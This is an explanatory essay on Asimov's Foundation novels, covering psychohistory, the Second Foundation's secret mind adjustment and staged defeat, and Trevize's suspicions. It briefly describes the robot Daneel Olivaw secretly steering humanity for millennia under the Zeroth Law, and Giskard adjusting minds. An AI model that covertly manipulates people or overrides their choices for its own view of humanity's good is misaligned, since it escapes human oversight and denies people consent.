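# Hidden guidance in Asimov's Foundation saga: the Second Foundation, R. Daneel Olivaw and the choice of Galaxia

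## What does a reader need to know about the two Foundations and Daneel Olivaw?

The *Foundation* saga is a series of science fiction novels by the American writer Isaac Asimov about the fall of a galactic empire and a plan to shorten the dark age that follows. Asimov published the first stories in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* between 1942 and 1950, and a small press collected them in three books: *Foundation* (1951), *Foundation and Empire* (1952) and *Second Foundation* (1953). He returned to the series about thirty years later and wrote four more novels, the last published in 1993, a year after his death.

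Twice in these books, people discover that someone has been secretly steering their history. In *Second Foundation*, the citizens of the First Foundation, a rising power at the galaxy's edge, learn of a hidden society of psychologists called the Second Foundation and set out to destroy it. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Golan Trevize, a politician from the same world, learns that the robot R. Daneel Olivaw has guided humanity for some twenty thousand years, and he lets the robot's work go on. Both episodes depend on surprise endings, so some readers may prefer to read the novels first. The First Foundation's hunters catch fifty psychologists whom the Second Foundation has sacrificed as decoys, and wrongly believe they have destroyed it. Trevize has already chosen to merge all human minds into one when he meets Daneel, who wanted him to make that choice.

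### Seldon's forecast and the Plan

The story opens on Trantor, a planet covered by a single city and the capital of an Empire of 25 million inhabited worlds. The mathematician Hari Seldon has invented psychohistory, a way to predict the behaviour of very large populations, and the authorities have put him on trial for what it predicts. In *The Foundation Trilogy*, he testifies that Trantor will lie in ruins within three centuries (in private he puts the probability at 92.5 per cent) and that the Empire, which has stood for twelve thousand years, will fall with it. Thirty thousand years of war and ignorance will pass before a second empire rises.

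Seldon does not claim that he can prevent the fall. He testifies that a trend running through nearly a quintillion people has enormous inertia, and that only a comparable number of people or a very long time can turn it. His project has only about a hundred thousand members, including families, and three hundred years. But a small push at the right moment could shorten the dark age to a single millennium. The Seldon Plan is the course he has calculated for that millennium.

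Seldon tells the court that his followers will do the work by compiling an *Encyclopedia Galactica*, a summary of all human knowledge. The court exiles them to Terminus, an empty planet on the rim with almost no metals, where they become the First Foundation. Seldon has wanted this exile all along. He has spent two and a half years preparing for it and has studied the chief judge, Linge Chen, more closely than anyone has ever studied a single man. Gaal Dornick, a young mathematician who has just joined Seldon, learns from a lawyer that Seldon visited him the day before only to provoke the authorities into acting sooner. When Gaal starts to say that he resents this, the lawyer interrupts to tell him it was necessary. Seldon also mentions a refuge at the opposite end of the galaxy, "at Star's End", but doesn't explain it further.

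Fifty years later a recorded image of Seldon appears in a vault on Terminus and tells the settlers that the Encyclopedia "is a fraud, and always has been". Seldon used the project to win a charter from the Emperor, bring the settlers out, and keep them busy until they could no longer turn back. By now the Empire has lost its outer provinces. Terminus has nuclear power but no metals, its neighbours are hostile kingdoms, and it has only one workable course of action left. Such a situation is called a Seldon crisis. The mayor, Salvor Hardin, resolves it by visiting three of the kingdoms and pointing out what will happen to them if the fourth, Anacreon, captures the secret of nuclear power. The three send Anacreon an ultimatum, and its troops leave within a week.

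The later crises follow the same pattern. In *Isaac Asimov's Foundation*, Wimmer and Wilkins describe how a tiny Foundation faces a stronger enemy and survives by recognising the historical forces at work and going along with them, after which Seldon's image confirms that it chose correctly. The settlers have every reason to feel used, since Seldon gave them and their parents fifty years of pointless work. Some let out muffled exclamations in the vault, but nobody turns against Seldon, and later generations revere him.

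### Why the forecast has to stay secret

Psychohistory works only if the population is large enough for statistics to apply, much as a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without being able to follow any one molecule. When the lawyer tells Gaal that his own chance of coming through the trial safely is 77.2 per cent, Gaal answers that calculations about one man mean nothing. Asimov adds that the population must also be "unaware of psychohistoric analysis", because otherwise its reactions will not be random.

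For example, suppose a traffic office correctly calculates that a bridge will jam at five o'clock if drivers don't know the forecast. If the office broadcasts it, many drivers will take the tunnel and jam that instead. The calculation no longer holds because it was based on drivers who hadn't heard the forecast. To correct it, the office would have to predict how people respond to the broadcast, and then how they respond to the corrected broadcast.

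Publicity can also hasten a predicted disaster, as when news that a bank may fail leads its depositors to withdraw their money. Seldon uses this effect to save his life. He warns Chen that word of the trial will spread, and that if the court executes him, people will conclude that the future holds nothing for them. Ambitious men will then grab what they can, and Trantor will fall in fifty years instead of three hundred.

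In the vault on Terminus, Seldon explains that if the settlers had seen through the Encyclopedia, they would have had more choices, and his mathematics could not have handled the additional variables. For the same reason, he sent only one psychologist to Terminus, who was in on the secret. He lets the settlers know that a Plan exists and that it ends in a second empire, and he asks them to teach this to their descendants, but he keeps the steps secret.

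Even this limited disclosure does harm. Three centuries on, the First Foundation's rulers take victory for granted and have grown complacent and dictatorial. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Psychohistory* entry, the plot of the whole trilogy depends on the condition of ignorance. The condition also gives any guardian of the Plan a respectable motive for hiding, because somebody has to correct the Plan when it drifts, and people would react to any correction they could see.

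Two further assumptions appear later in the trilogy: society must not change fundamentally, and humans must keep responding to events as they always have. Trevize eventually adds that humans must be the only intelligent beings in the galaxy.

### The Mule

Wimmer and Wilkins think psychohistory is a brilliant idea but removes any real threat from the plot, because Seldon arranged everything before he died. According to Sci Phi Journal's *Revisiting the Foundation Trilogy* (2017), John W. Campbell, Asimov's editor at *Astounding*, pushed him to add a source of conflict. The result was the Mule, who appears about three hundred years after the founding of Terminus.

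The Mule is a mutant who can sense and alter other people's emotions. He usually instils fear or complete devotion to himself. In the novels, such a change is called an adjustment, and any human or robot who can make one is called a mentalic. Psychohistory could not have foreseen the Mule because it predicts the behaviour of large populations, not individuals. He also breaks its assumption that human reactions stay constant, because people near him react as he wishes.

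World after world surrenders to the Mule. The leaders of the First Foundation assume he is the next Seldon crisis and gather in the vault to hear how they will win. Seldon's image talks about a civil war between the Foundation and its own traders, which the Mule's arrival has prevented. Then the power on Terminus fails under the Mule's attack, and the First Foundation falls.

A young married couple, Toran and Bayta Darell, escape with the psychologist Ebling Mis and a pitiful clown, Magnifico, who has apparently run away from the Mule's court. They reach the great library on Trantor, where Mis works himself nearly to death searching for the Second Foundation. When Mis is about to say where it is, Bayta shoots him. She has realized that Magnifico is the Mule and has been driving Mis on by tampering with his mind. Bayta was able to stop the Mule because he had never tampered with her mind.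 She had liked him without any interference, and he valued that too much to change it.

Han Pritcher, another of the Mule's victims, shows what adjustment does to a person. He is an intelligence agent of the First Foundation who works against the Mule during the war. After the Mule adjusts him, he serves the Mule loyally and helps him look for the Second Foundation. Pritcher keeps his memories and most of his skill, but he has changed sides without being persuaded. The First Foundation has therefore experienced mental control, as a conquered people, before it has to decide, after the Mule is gone, what to make of a hidden society with similar powers. According to Gunn's (2022) plot summary in *The Foundation Trilogy by Isaac Asimov*, the conspirators who meet on Terminus some sixty years later find it intolerable that psychologists might be controlling their minds.

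### Daneel and the Three Laws

Asimov wrote about robots in the same years and for the same magazine, with no connection to the Foundation. His robots obey three built-in rules, which he first set out in full in the story "Runaround" in March 1942, two months before the first Foundation story. He credited Campbell with formulating them. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* entry gives the text:

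1. A robot must never injure a human being, and it must not "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
2. It has to do what human beings order it to do, unless the orders "would conflict with the First Law".
3. It has to "protect its own existence", so long as this "does not conflict with the First or Second Law".

Each law gives way to the ones above it. The original three describe a servant and protect individual human beings, but they don't mention humanity as a whole. In 1985 Asimov added the Zeroth Law, which ranks above the other three and forbids a robot to harm humanity.

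R. Daneel Olivaw (the R stands for robot) first appeared in *The Caves of Steel*, a detective novel serialized in 1953 and published as a book in 1954. Elijah Baley, a human detective from one of the vast enclosed cities of an overcrowded Earth, has to solve a politically dangerous murder. His superiors partner him with Daneel, a robot that nobody can tell from a man and whom Baley, according to SFcrowsnest, "despises on principle". The two work together again in *The Naked Sun* (1957). In both books Daneel is an investigator and a colleague, with no power over minds and no plan for humanity.

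### Two series joined late

Asimov grew tired of the series and tried to end it by revealing where the Second Foundation was in a story published in January 1948. Campbell made him change the ending and promise one more story. In that last story, which ran from November 1949 to January 1950, the First Foundation hunts for the Second.

Thirty years of letters from readers, and finally a $50,000 advance from the publisher Doubleday, brought him back with *Foundation's Edge* in 1982. He then began to tie the robot books to the Foundation books. Asimov's *Author's Note* to *Prelude to Foundation* (1988) includes the admission that he had no such union in mind when he wrote the first story, and that the combined history may not be consistent, since he never planned it to be. The note lists fourteen books in story order. (It dates *Foundation and Earth* to 1983, three years too early.)

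The table below is in order of publication. Its story dates, most of them approximate, count from the founding of Terminus because calendar dates conflict. In 1955 Asimov put Seldon's birth around the year 47,000, but later chronologies that include the robot novels put the founding in the 237th century. Giskard is a robot who can read and adjust minds, and Gaia is a planet whose inhabitants share one consciousness.

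| Book | Published | Story date | Hidden guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Foundation* | 1951 | Year −2 to 160 | Second Foundation, barely mentioned |
| *Foundation and Empire* | 1952 | Year 195 to 310 | Second Foundation, sought in vain |
| *Second Foundation* | 1953 | Year 315 to 377 | Second Foundation, hunted |
| *The Caves of Steel*, *The Naked Sun* | 1954, 1957 | 20,000 years before Terminus | None |
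| *Foundation's Edge* | 1982 | Year 498 | Second Foundation and Gaia |
| *The Robots of Dawn* | 1983 | Two years after *The Naked Sun* | Giskard |
| *Robots and Empire* | 1985 | Two centuries after that | Giskard and Daneel |
| *Foundation and Earth* | 1986 | Year 498 | Daneel, behind Gaia |
| *Prelude to Foundation* | 1988 | 50 years before Terminus | Daneel, under a human name |
| *Forward the Foundation* | 1993 | The last 40 years before Terminus | Daneel, under a human name |

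The serial about the hunt for the Second Foundation ended more than three years before Daneel first appeared in print and thirty-six years before the novel in which Trevize meets him. Nothing in the trilogy can therefore be a planted clue to Daneel. Asimov reinterpreted events he had written without Daneel when he placed the robot behind Seldon's work in the later novels.

According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Foundation [series]* entry, some readers think the merger damaged both series. The encyclopedia's article on psychohistory treats the hidden robots as an anticlimax. It adds that Asimov strongly doubted psychohistory could work, which may have led him to put someone behind the scenes to make history come out right.

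Writers give different lengths for the robots' rule because they measure different things. Daneel's career, from the murder case on Earth to his meeting with Trevize, covers about twenty thousand years. One discussion of the novels puts the Empire that the robots designed at about fifteen thousand years, longer than the twelve thousand the prosecutor cites at Seldon's trial.

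## How did the First Foundation come to hunt the Second?

The founding records mention the Second Foundation only once, and place it at the other end of the galaxy, at Star's End. Its psychologists stay hidden for three centuries, until they must reveal themselves to stop the Mule. About sixty years later, a small group on Terminus sets out to find them.

Asimov explains the Second Foundation's work mainly through two conversations between the First Speaker, its leader, and a student he is training for its council. The leader's title means only that he speaks first at council meetings.

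### How the Second Foundation works

The Second Foundation keeps the Plan, a vast set of equations, in the Prime Radiant, a plain black cube that projects them onto two walls, each thirty feet long and ten feet high. Seldon's equations appear in black and later corrections in red. The First Speaker shocks the Student by telling him that the Plan is neither complete nor correct. Seldon did the best he could, but more than a dozen generations have since checked his predictions against nearly four hundred years of history, and the Second Foundation now knows more than he did. It knows much less about machines, and none of its members could repair the Prime Radiant. The First Foundation's engineers might be able to copy the device, but they must never hear of it.

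Anyone who wants to join the council has to contribute a correction to the Plan. Five boards check the mathematics, and the candidate defends it against hostile questioning. The examiners review it again two years later, because some errors take months or years to come to light. If the correction passes, it enters the Plan without its author's name.

The First Speaker's own correction deals with a struggle between rival leaders for control of the Second Empire, nearly four centuries in the future. He calculated a 12.64 per cent chance that some of them would compromise, which he found would make the Empire rigid and then lead to worse civil wars than an open contest would. He worked out how to prevent such a compromise.

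The psychologists then adjust minds to make real people behave as the corrected equations require. They acquire this ability through years of training, whereas the Mule was born with it. They adjust as few people as possible and choose those with influence, such as officials, business leaders and scholars. They also prefer to create an attitude rather than use force. If they burned an archive to keep researchers out, people would ask who had done it, so it is safer to make the public afraid to go in. One character in the novel suspects them of protecting the Mule's old palace this way.

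### The trap for the Mule

In "Search by the Mule", the first half of *Second Foundation*, the psychologists use these skills against a conqueror with similar powers. The Mule rules a tenth of the galaxy and has spent five years looking for them. He sends Han Pritcher, an officer he converted, on one more expedition with an ambitious young man named Bail Channis. The Mule hasn't converted Channis because he thinks conversion weakens a person's drive. Channis is a Second Foundation agent, and he guides the ship to the kingdom of Tazenda, which his colleagues have spent three years disguising as their base.

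The Mule follows with his fleet and destroys the planet Tazenda, but he senses that Channis is only pretending to be dismayed. He forces his way into Channis's mind and finds that Channis believes the Second Foundation's real base is Rossem, a poor world nearby. The belief is sincere but false. Channis had volunteered for drastic mental surgery that replaced his knowledge of the true location, because the Mule would have seen through a lie.

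The First Speaker of the time then appears and tells the Mule that he has lost. Agents are on their way to his capital, Kalgan, to turn his empire against him, and he can't get home soon enough to stop them. In despair, the Mule drops his defences for an instant, and the First Speaker alters his mind so that he forgets about the Second Foundation. The Mule goes home and rules peacefully for the few years he has left. At the real base, the psychologists restore Channis's original mind from a recording.

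In the second half of the novel, the Second Foundation again gives its pursuers a false location and again relies on someone who believes it is the real one. Unlike Channis, who had agreed to the surgery, the girl who plays the same role doesn't know that anyone has altered her mind.

### What happens once people know

To stop the Mule and save the Plan, the Second Foundation's psychologists had to reveal that they existed and show part of their power. This exposure endangered the Plan, because the people it guided learned that hidden guardians had been acting on them.

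The First Speaker gives the Student an exercise in which history has taken a path whose probability under the Plan was less than one per cent. The Student must estimate how long this can go on before nobody can correct it. The First Speaker then tells him that it really happened, half a century ago, and puts the Plan's present chance of success at 21.4 per cent.

The Student comes back a week later, angry at his own results. Before the Mule, he says, people on Terminus were sure of winning but didn't know when or how, so they kept working. Now they know that someone is watching over them and will not let them fall. Most will stop trying and become soft and pleasure-loving, and the Plan will fail because it depends on their effort.

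He expects a minority to become hostile instead, and to turn part of the First Foundation's energy against its guardians. He derives this from "Korillov's Theorem", which Asimov leaves unexplained. He also sees a smaller chance that the First Foundation, which has always concentrated on the physical sciences, will take up psychology. The First Speaker replies that the First Foundation has already done so.

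Most people in the First Foundation count on the Second Foundation to protect them, as Asimov shows in several small scenes. When war comes, a sailor tells a reporter that he expects the Second Foundation to step in if things get bad enough, and he is surprised that anyone might think otherwise. A housemaid complains that it could stop the enemy now and save everyone the trouble. In a school essay, fourteen-year-old Arcadia Darell dismisses fear of the Second Foundation as superstition. The government does nothing about the matter, and only a handful of private citizens hunt the Second Foundation.

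In the earlier conversation, the First Speaker gives a further reason to expect hostility. When he asks why the Second Foundation has to hide, the Student repeats what he has learned in class, that predictions fail when people know about them. The First Speaker calls this incomplete because it explains only why the details of the Plan must stay secret. The society itself has to hide, he says, because people "would resent a ruling class of psychologists" and would fight to prevent one.

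The psychologists do intend to become that class. The Student explains that humans have learned to control the physical world but have left themselves and their societies to chance and intuition. No culture has ever been more than about 55 per cent stable. The Plan aims at a civilisation based on mental science, which only a tiny minority has the talent to lead. If that minority took power now, it would be a benevolent dictatorship that could last only by forcing everyone else down to the level of brutes. The psychologists find this repugnant, so they have allowed a thousand years for people to become ready for such leaders. In that time the First Foundation is to unite the galaxy politically, while the Second trains its future rulers.

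Any forecaster would have the statistical reason for secrecy, even one who wanted nothing for himself, but the political reason applies only to people who plan to rule. The Student has reached the last stage of his training without hearing the political reason, and the First Speaker admits that nobody mentions it in the classroom. The psychologists also have a practical reason to hide. They are few and have no fleet, so an enemy who found their world could kill them all.

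The Mule explains resentment more simply: "the human mind resents control". For this reason he refuses when Pritcher, having proved his loyalty, offers to serve him without the conversion. He predicts that Pritcher would kill him the moment he was free. The suggestion hurts Pritcher, who feels only devotion.

### Darell's group and the brain-wave evidence

The First Foundation began studying the mind in the decades after the Mule. Its scientists concentrated on electroencephalography, the recording of electrical activity in the brain. The greatest of them, Kleise, collected recordings from officials, intellectuals and business leaders because he reasoned that a hidden power would work through influential people. In some of these recordings, part of the frontal-lobe curve was flat where it should have swung strongly. Kleise called this the Tamper Plateau.

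After Kleise's death, his student Pelleas Anthor brings the records to Toran Darell, the leading living expert. Darell is the son of Bayta Darell, who stopped the Mule from finding the Second Foundation. One of Darell's guests objects that the plateau may be normal. Anthor answers that Kleise found it in almost one in a thousand of the people he studied, and asks how often Darell has seen it anywhere else. Darell agrees that someone has tampered with these minds. He says that even amnesia only suppresses a memory, whereas here something is missing altogether.

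This is good evidence of tampering but weaker evidence of who did it. The Mule could also have produced such a plateau, though he has been dead for more than fifty years. Anthor also describes the behavior of only one affected person, a financier who, he says, got the government to take a critic of the Second Foundation off the air.

That critic is one of the five men who meet at Darell's house. Darell tells his guests that they were chosen for their backgrounds. Only some of them give a motive of their own.

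| Member | Background | Reason for joining |
|---|---|---|
| Toran Darell | Brain researcher | Wants people to be their own masters |
| Pelleas Anthor | Kleise's student, aged 29 | Says he is continuing Kleise's work |
| Jole Turbor | Broadcaster | Opposes blind faith in the Second Foundation |
| Homir Munn | Librarian with the largest private collection on the Mule | Helps reluctantly, as a scholar |
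| Elvett Semic | Retired physicist | States none; Anthor points to his mathematics |

Darell's motive is the only one Asimov develops. He once worked with Kleise but left, and he tells the group that he knew what they would discover and preferred to think that "our Foundation was captain of its collective soul". In private he says that only the fight against this enemy has given his life meaning since his wife died. He feels that the enemy, by controlling his destiny, has taken away his dignity and turned the universe into "a hateful and deadly chess game". He objects to living out a course somebody else has chosen, not to any loss of wealth or safety.

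Darell is also hiding from the group that he learned to detect tampering years ago and only pretended to give up. Kleise had assistants, subjects and a university, and any of them could have betrayed him, so Darell works at home and does most of the mathematics in his head. He reasons that some electrical difference in the brain must allow a mentalic to sense and control emotions, and he hopes to use that difference to work out how to recognise one. He confides only in Semic, who can order the parts for a small device without attracting attention.

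### Munn and Arcadia on Kalgan

The group hopes to learn more from the records of the Mule's own search, which are in his palace on Kalgan. Munn can ask to see them without arousing suspicion, since everyone knows he collects material on the Mule. Darell's daughter, Arcadia, listens to the meeting through a home-made receiver and stows away on Munn's ship. Darell lets her go because a fuss would draw attention to the mission.

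Kalgan's ruler, Lord Stettin, wants an empire and at first refuses to let Munn into the palace. Arcadia has tea with Stettin's mistress, Lady Callia, who seems kind and rather stupid. Arcadia tells her that the Second Foundation may now favour Kalgan as the centre of the new Empire, and that the palace records could settle the question. Callia repeats this to Stettin, and within an hour he has given Munn permission to enter and sent five hundred warships on manoeuvres. Two weeks later he decides to keep Munn on Kalgan as an adviser and begins to think of Arcadia as a future wife.

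Callia smuggles Arcadia out of the palace and tells her to hurry home to Terminus. As they part, Arcadia sees a flash of cold amusement in Callia's eyes and concludes that Callia belongs to the Second Foundation. Soon afterwards Arcadia comes to believe she knows where the Second Foundation is. She is afraid that her enemies will use her to trap others on Terminus, so she buys a ticket to Trantor, her birthplace. At the spaceport Preem Palver, a trade representative for a Trantorian farm co-operative, passes her off as his niece and bribes a police lieutenant to let her through.

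Back on Terminus, Anthor shows Darell the lieutenant's brain record, which has the Tamper Plateau, and urges him to go to Trantor and fetch his daughter, Arcadia. Darell badly wants to go, but he refuses because the Second Foundation may have calculated how he will react. Anthor points out that they may have allowed for this too. Darell admits that the reasoning could go on forever, but he has an argument for stopping there. He would have stayed at home if nobody had interfered with Arcadia, so if someone did lure her away, it must have been to make him move.

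Stettin now attacks the First Foundation. (Asimov dates the start of the war to 348 and its decisive battle to 377. The later date fits Arcadia's birth in 362.) He soon destroys a squadron in the Ifni sector and pushes the First Foundation back to the small group of kingdoms it controlled in its early days. Then he waits, because he believes its people will prepare nothing while they expect the Second Foundation to save them. Munn has given him reason to think that the Second Foundation does not exist.

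Stettin has misjudged the First Foundation, which uses the delay to improve its ships, train its forces and strengthen its planets. It wins the decisive victory of the war at the battle of Quoriston, where its fleet lures some three hundred Kalganian ships into a chosen region of space. Seventy-five Foundation ships attack from the front, while another squadron leaves through hyperspace and returns at a prearranged time.

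Palver is aboard one of the Foundation's ships during the battle. Arcadia has persuaded him that he can make a fortune selling food to Terminus, and has asked him to take her father a five-word message. She whispered it to him and forbade him to write it down.

### "A circle has no end"

After the war the five men meet again at Darell's house. Munn tells them that the Second Foundation doesn't exist. His brain record was normal before he left for Kalgan, but a new one has the Tamper Plateau. Anthor argues that the Second Foundation is on Kalgan. Darell disagrees with both and explains Arcadia's message, "A circle has no end."

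Everyone who looked for the Second Foundation had started from Terminus, on the galaxy's rim, and searched for the opposite end. But the galaxy is roughly a disc, and a traveller who follows its rim comes back to where he started. So Darell concludes that the Second Foundation is on Terminus.

Darell then switches on his device. It produces Mental Static, a signal that ordinary people can't feel but that causes mentalics terrible pain. Anthor collapses. Under questioning, he confesses that he is an agent of the Second Foundation, and the group finds about fifty of his colleagues. Darell suggests exiling them to a planet saturated with Mental Static and sterilising them, so that the Second Foundation will be gone in fifty years, or perhaps killing them quietly.

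Darell still worries that a mentalic could have planted Arcadia's answer, because it came to her suddenly. He records her brain waves and finds no plateau. Father and daughter are relieved, and Darell believes that the First Foundation will now inherit the Second Empire by itself.

### The staged defeat

The last chapter returns to the First Speaker and the Student. The Second Foundation has staged its own destruction and remains intact, with its base on Trantor. The First Speaker is Preem Palver.

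The fifty prisoners were members who had agreed to be caught, knowing they faced death or life imprisonment. When the Student asks whether fewer would have been enough, the First Speaker says a smaller number would not have convinced anyone.

Arcadia's insight came from the Second Foundation, which had adjusted her on Trantor soon after her birth. When a mentalic changes an adult, he flattens an existing pattern, which leaves the plateau. A newborn has no settled pattern to flatten. Arcadia's brain developed with the change already in it, so her record looked normal and Darell's test could not have detected the change.

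The war with Stettin was also part of the scheme. The Mule's conquest had damaged the confidence of people on Terminus, and they needed to beat a strong enemy by themselves to regain it. They hated the Second Foundation but also relied on it for protection, so they would have panicked if they had believed it destroyed before Stettin attacked. After winning the war, they could accept its loss without fear.

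Seldon was speaking as a social scientist when he placed the Second Foundation at the other end of the galaxy. In his time Terminus was the poorest and most remote edge of civilisation, and its social opposite was Trantor, the crowded capital near the galaxy's centre. The galaxy's shape also points to Trantor, since a spiral followed inwards from the rim ends at the centre.

The hunters had learned a good deal by the time they stopped looking:

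| What the hunters believed | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Someone was adjusting influential people | Right |
| Callia was an agent, and someone arranged Arcadia's escape | Right |
| Anthor was an agent | Right, though he was there to be caught |
| Mental Static disables a mentalic | Right |
| The Second Foundation was on Terminus | Wrong; it was on Trantor |
| The fifty prisoners were all that was left of it | Wrong |
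| Arcadia worked out the answer herself | Wrong |
| A normal brain record rules out adjustment | Wrong for someone adjusted in infancy |
| The First Foundation won its own war | Partly right; it did the fighting, but the psychologists had arranged the war |

Darell's science was sound, and he was right to ask whether anyone had adjusted his daughter's mind. But he wrongly treated the absence of a plateau as proof that nobody had. His test had only ever identified people whose minds had been changed after fully forming. The Second Foundation's psychologists had also placed Anthor in the group from the beginning, so they could influence what it looked for and when.

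They still ran a risk. The First Speaker had warned the Student that, for the first time in the Plan's history, the unexpected act of one person could destroy it. Darell was well placed to be that person because of his private research and his habit of doing the opposite of what he wanted.

The deception deals with all the dangers the Student had listed. People who think they have no guardian must rely on themselves again, the hostile minority has nobody left to fight, and psychology becomes much less urgent. The population is also unaware once more that it is being guided, as Seldon's equations require. The deception works for about 120 years, until Golan Trevize begins to suspect that the Second Foundation survives.

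### Should readers welcome this ending?

Asimov presents the ending as happy, with the Plan back on course and Palver content. Charles Elkins (1976), in *Isaac Asimov's FOUNDATION Novels*, objected from a Marxist point of view. He argued that psychohistory resembles the crude Marxism of the 1930s, which held that history obeys laws as rigid as those of physics. Ordinary people in the trilogy become pawns. They can resist, as Darell does, but doing so only confirms the Plan.

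Elkins also found contempt for the public in the books, citing the passage in which the First Speaker reflects on twenty-five years of forcing "stubborn and stupid human beings" back to the path. He compared the planned Second Empire to the scheme of Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian thinker who wanted a council of scientists and artists to decide humanity's future. Elkins thought Asimov was offering a modern version of the same idea, rule by technical experts.

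Elkins's deepest disagreement with Asimov concerns knowledge. As Elkins reads Marx, people become free when they understand the forces that act on them, because they can then change those forces. In the trilogy, only the guardians understand these forces, and the Plan breaks down if everyone else does too. Elkins called this kind of ignorance the essence of slavery. He thought the books were popular because modern readers already feel powerless before problems they can't understand and leave the solutions to experts. He offered no evidence from readers for this.

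The charge of fatalism is the weakest part of his case. When the Student says that a certain kind of society could never arise by itself, the First Speaker interrupts to tell him that psychohistory deals only in probabilities and that "never" is a lazy word. By the First Speaker's own figures, the Plan is more likely to fail than to succeed. Elkins himself noted that it stays on course only because the guardians step in. (He also wrote of twelve guardians in addition to the First Speaker, apparently because Asimov calls this First Speaker the twelfth to hold the office.)

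His political objection is stronger without fatalism. If the future were fixed, the psychologists could say they were only helping along what had to happen. But they admit that several different Second Empires could arise, between nine hundred and seventeen hundred years after the Plan began, and that they will accept only one. They have chosen for everyone else the Empire that they will govern.

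The novel also makes a case for them. If the Plan fails, the galaxy faces the full dark age that Seldon predicted. The Mule has shown what a mentalic can do when he wants power for himself, and the Second Foundation was the only force able to stop him. Its members could try to rule by force now, but they think this would be wrong and are willing to wait another six centuries. Fifty of them give up their lives or freedom for the Plan, which will not be completed in their lifetimes.

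Asimov also argues that humans suffer because language conveys thoughts and feelings so badly that people have never really understood one another, and this isolation makes them fearful and cruel. The psychologists have learned to understand each other almost completely. If he is right, they have something valuable to teach, and a society run on their principles might be kinder than any before it. Elkins replied that this argument puts all the blame on speech and leaves out political and economic oppression.

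The promise to wait until people are ready is less generous than it sounds, because the psychologists arrange the conditions that will make people ready. When the public accepts them as leaders, its consent will be partly their work. Unlike the fifty prisoners, who chose their sacrifice, Arcadia had no choice, and neither did the crews who died at Ifni in a war that the psychologists had arranged to restore morale.

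Poli, Darell's maid, comes close to this objection. She lost an uncle in an earlier war with Kalgan, and when she sees another war coming, she says that Seldon's must be "a wicked plan to have so much fighting and killing in it", but adds that Seldon surely knew better than she does. Darell, at the breakfast table, asks whether she said something.

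## Why did Trevize choose Galaxia over both Foundations?

Asimov opens *Foundation's Edge* (1982) in the 498th year after the founding of Terminus, almost halfway through the Plan's thousand years. The First Foundation now leads a federation with a strong economic hold on over a third of the galaxy's political units, and no one has even scratched one of its ships for 120 years. Its people have been debating whether to move the capital to the grander worlds near the galaxy's centre, which the mayor, Harla Branno, insists is too soon. Seldon's recorded image then appears in the vault and agrees with her in almost the same words.

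Golan Trevize, a 32-year-old member of the governing council, thinks the image was far too accurate. When he challenges the Plan in the council chamber, Branno arrests him for treason.

### A forecast that fits too well

The two of them argue that night in the novel's second chapter, available online as Zhangyue's *Mayor*, a bookseller's sample. Trevize points out that Seldon's image has appeared eight times and has never before been right in every detail. It was completely wrong two centuries ago, when the Mule came. The Mule wrecked the Plan, and only the Second Foundation could have repaired it. But the First Foundation believes it wiped out the Second Foundation 120 years ago, so Trevize asks who has kept history on course for the five generations since.

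Suppose a navigator predicts where a ship will be after 500 days at sea, then stays ashore. On day 300, a storm blows the ship far off its route. If the ship is still exactly where he predicted on day 500, the most likely explanation is that someone on board has been steering.

Branno raises two other possibilities, that someone forged the recording or that she understands history well enough to have reached Seldon's conclusions by herself. Trevize thinks forgery is possible but believes the image is genuine, and he finds a surviving Second Foundation more likely than a brilliant mayor. He explains how it could have survived by comparing its hunters with the Mule, who was defeated because he left just one fugitive, Bayta Darell, free of his control. The hunters on Terminus would likewise have had to catch every psychologist in the galaxy to destroy the Second Foundation permanently.

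Trevize's reasoning is good, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. The image's accuracy makes it likely that somebody is correcting the Plan. He assumes this must be the Second Foundation because he has never heard of anyone else who could do it.

Branno then asks him why people shouldn't be thankful and follow the path laid out for them, if the psychologists are still at work. Trevize replies that the psychologists are working for themselves, and will move in as the ruling elite after the First Foundation has laboured and bled for a thousand years. He wants his descendants to enjoy what their ancestors built. He calls Seldon a greater threat than the Mule if people let the Plan go through, because the Mule was mortal and the Second Foundation seems not to be. He says he would destroy the Second Foundation if he knew how. Toran Darell made much the same complaint during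 the earlier hunt, but Trevize puts more emphasis on who gets the reward.

### Branno's policy

Branno has long believed all this. She has wanted to silence Trevize for months, because she thinks the Second Foundation will get rid of anyone who announces its existence and may then turn on the people around him. She lacked the power to act against a councilman until Seldon's approval made her untouchable for about a day.

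She also answers the fear that the psychologists control her. She reasons that taking over too many people would attract notice and distort the Plan, so they must interfere as seldom and as lightly as possible. She concludes that neither she nor Trevize is under control, but admits that she might not know if she were, and sees no point in pursuing the question.

Branno threatens Trevize with life imprisonment or death unless he leaves Terminus to find out whether the Second Foundation exists and where it is. To hide his purpose, he will travel with Janov Pelorat, an elderly historian who hopes to find Earth, the lost planet where humanity began. Branno assures Trevize that they can speak freely because a shield based on Darell's Mental Static protects the house. Afterwards she tells her security chief, Liono Kodell, that there was no shield, because using one would have shown the Second Foundation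 that the First Foundation had it.

She doesn't expect Trevize to survive. She hopes he will draw the psychologists' attention while she completes her own preparations, and perhaps tempt them to reveal themselves. She sends Munn Li Compor, a friend of Trevize's who has informed on him, to follow in another ship. Compor is secretly an agent of the Second Foundation.

Wimmer and Wilkins, in *Foundation's Edge by Isaac Asimov*, write that Branno means to crush every rival power and found the Second Empire five hundred years early, because she can't bear to be a footnote in history. They point out that the same daring made Salvor Hardin a hero when Terminus was weak. Now that the First Foundation is the strongest power in the galaxy, Asimov presents that daring as a fault.

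### The guides find that someone is guiding them

Stor Gendibal is Trevize's counterpart in the Second Foundation on Trantor. He is a young member of its council of twelve Speakers and hopes to become the youngest First Speaker in history. He has noticed that the Plan is running suspiciously well, even allowing for the Second Foundation's own corrections. In a private audience, he tells the First Speaker, Quindor Shandess, that an unknown group, probably stronger than the Second Foundation, is manipulating the Plan. Since its members seem to have the Mule's powers but use them to protect the Plan, the two men call them the Anti-Mules.

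Only Shandess supports Gendibal, and the other Speakers threaten to expel Gendibal for his claim. Wimmer and Wilkins find this behaviour atrocious, since the Speakers have the mathematics to test the claim and ignore it. One Speaker, Delora Delarmi, uses the dispute to pursue power for herself. The psychologists of the trilogy had seemed almost free of such motives, and they justified their future rule partly by how well they understood themselves and each other.

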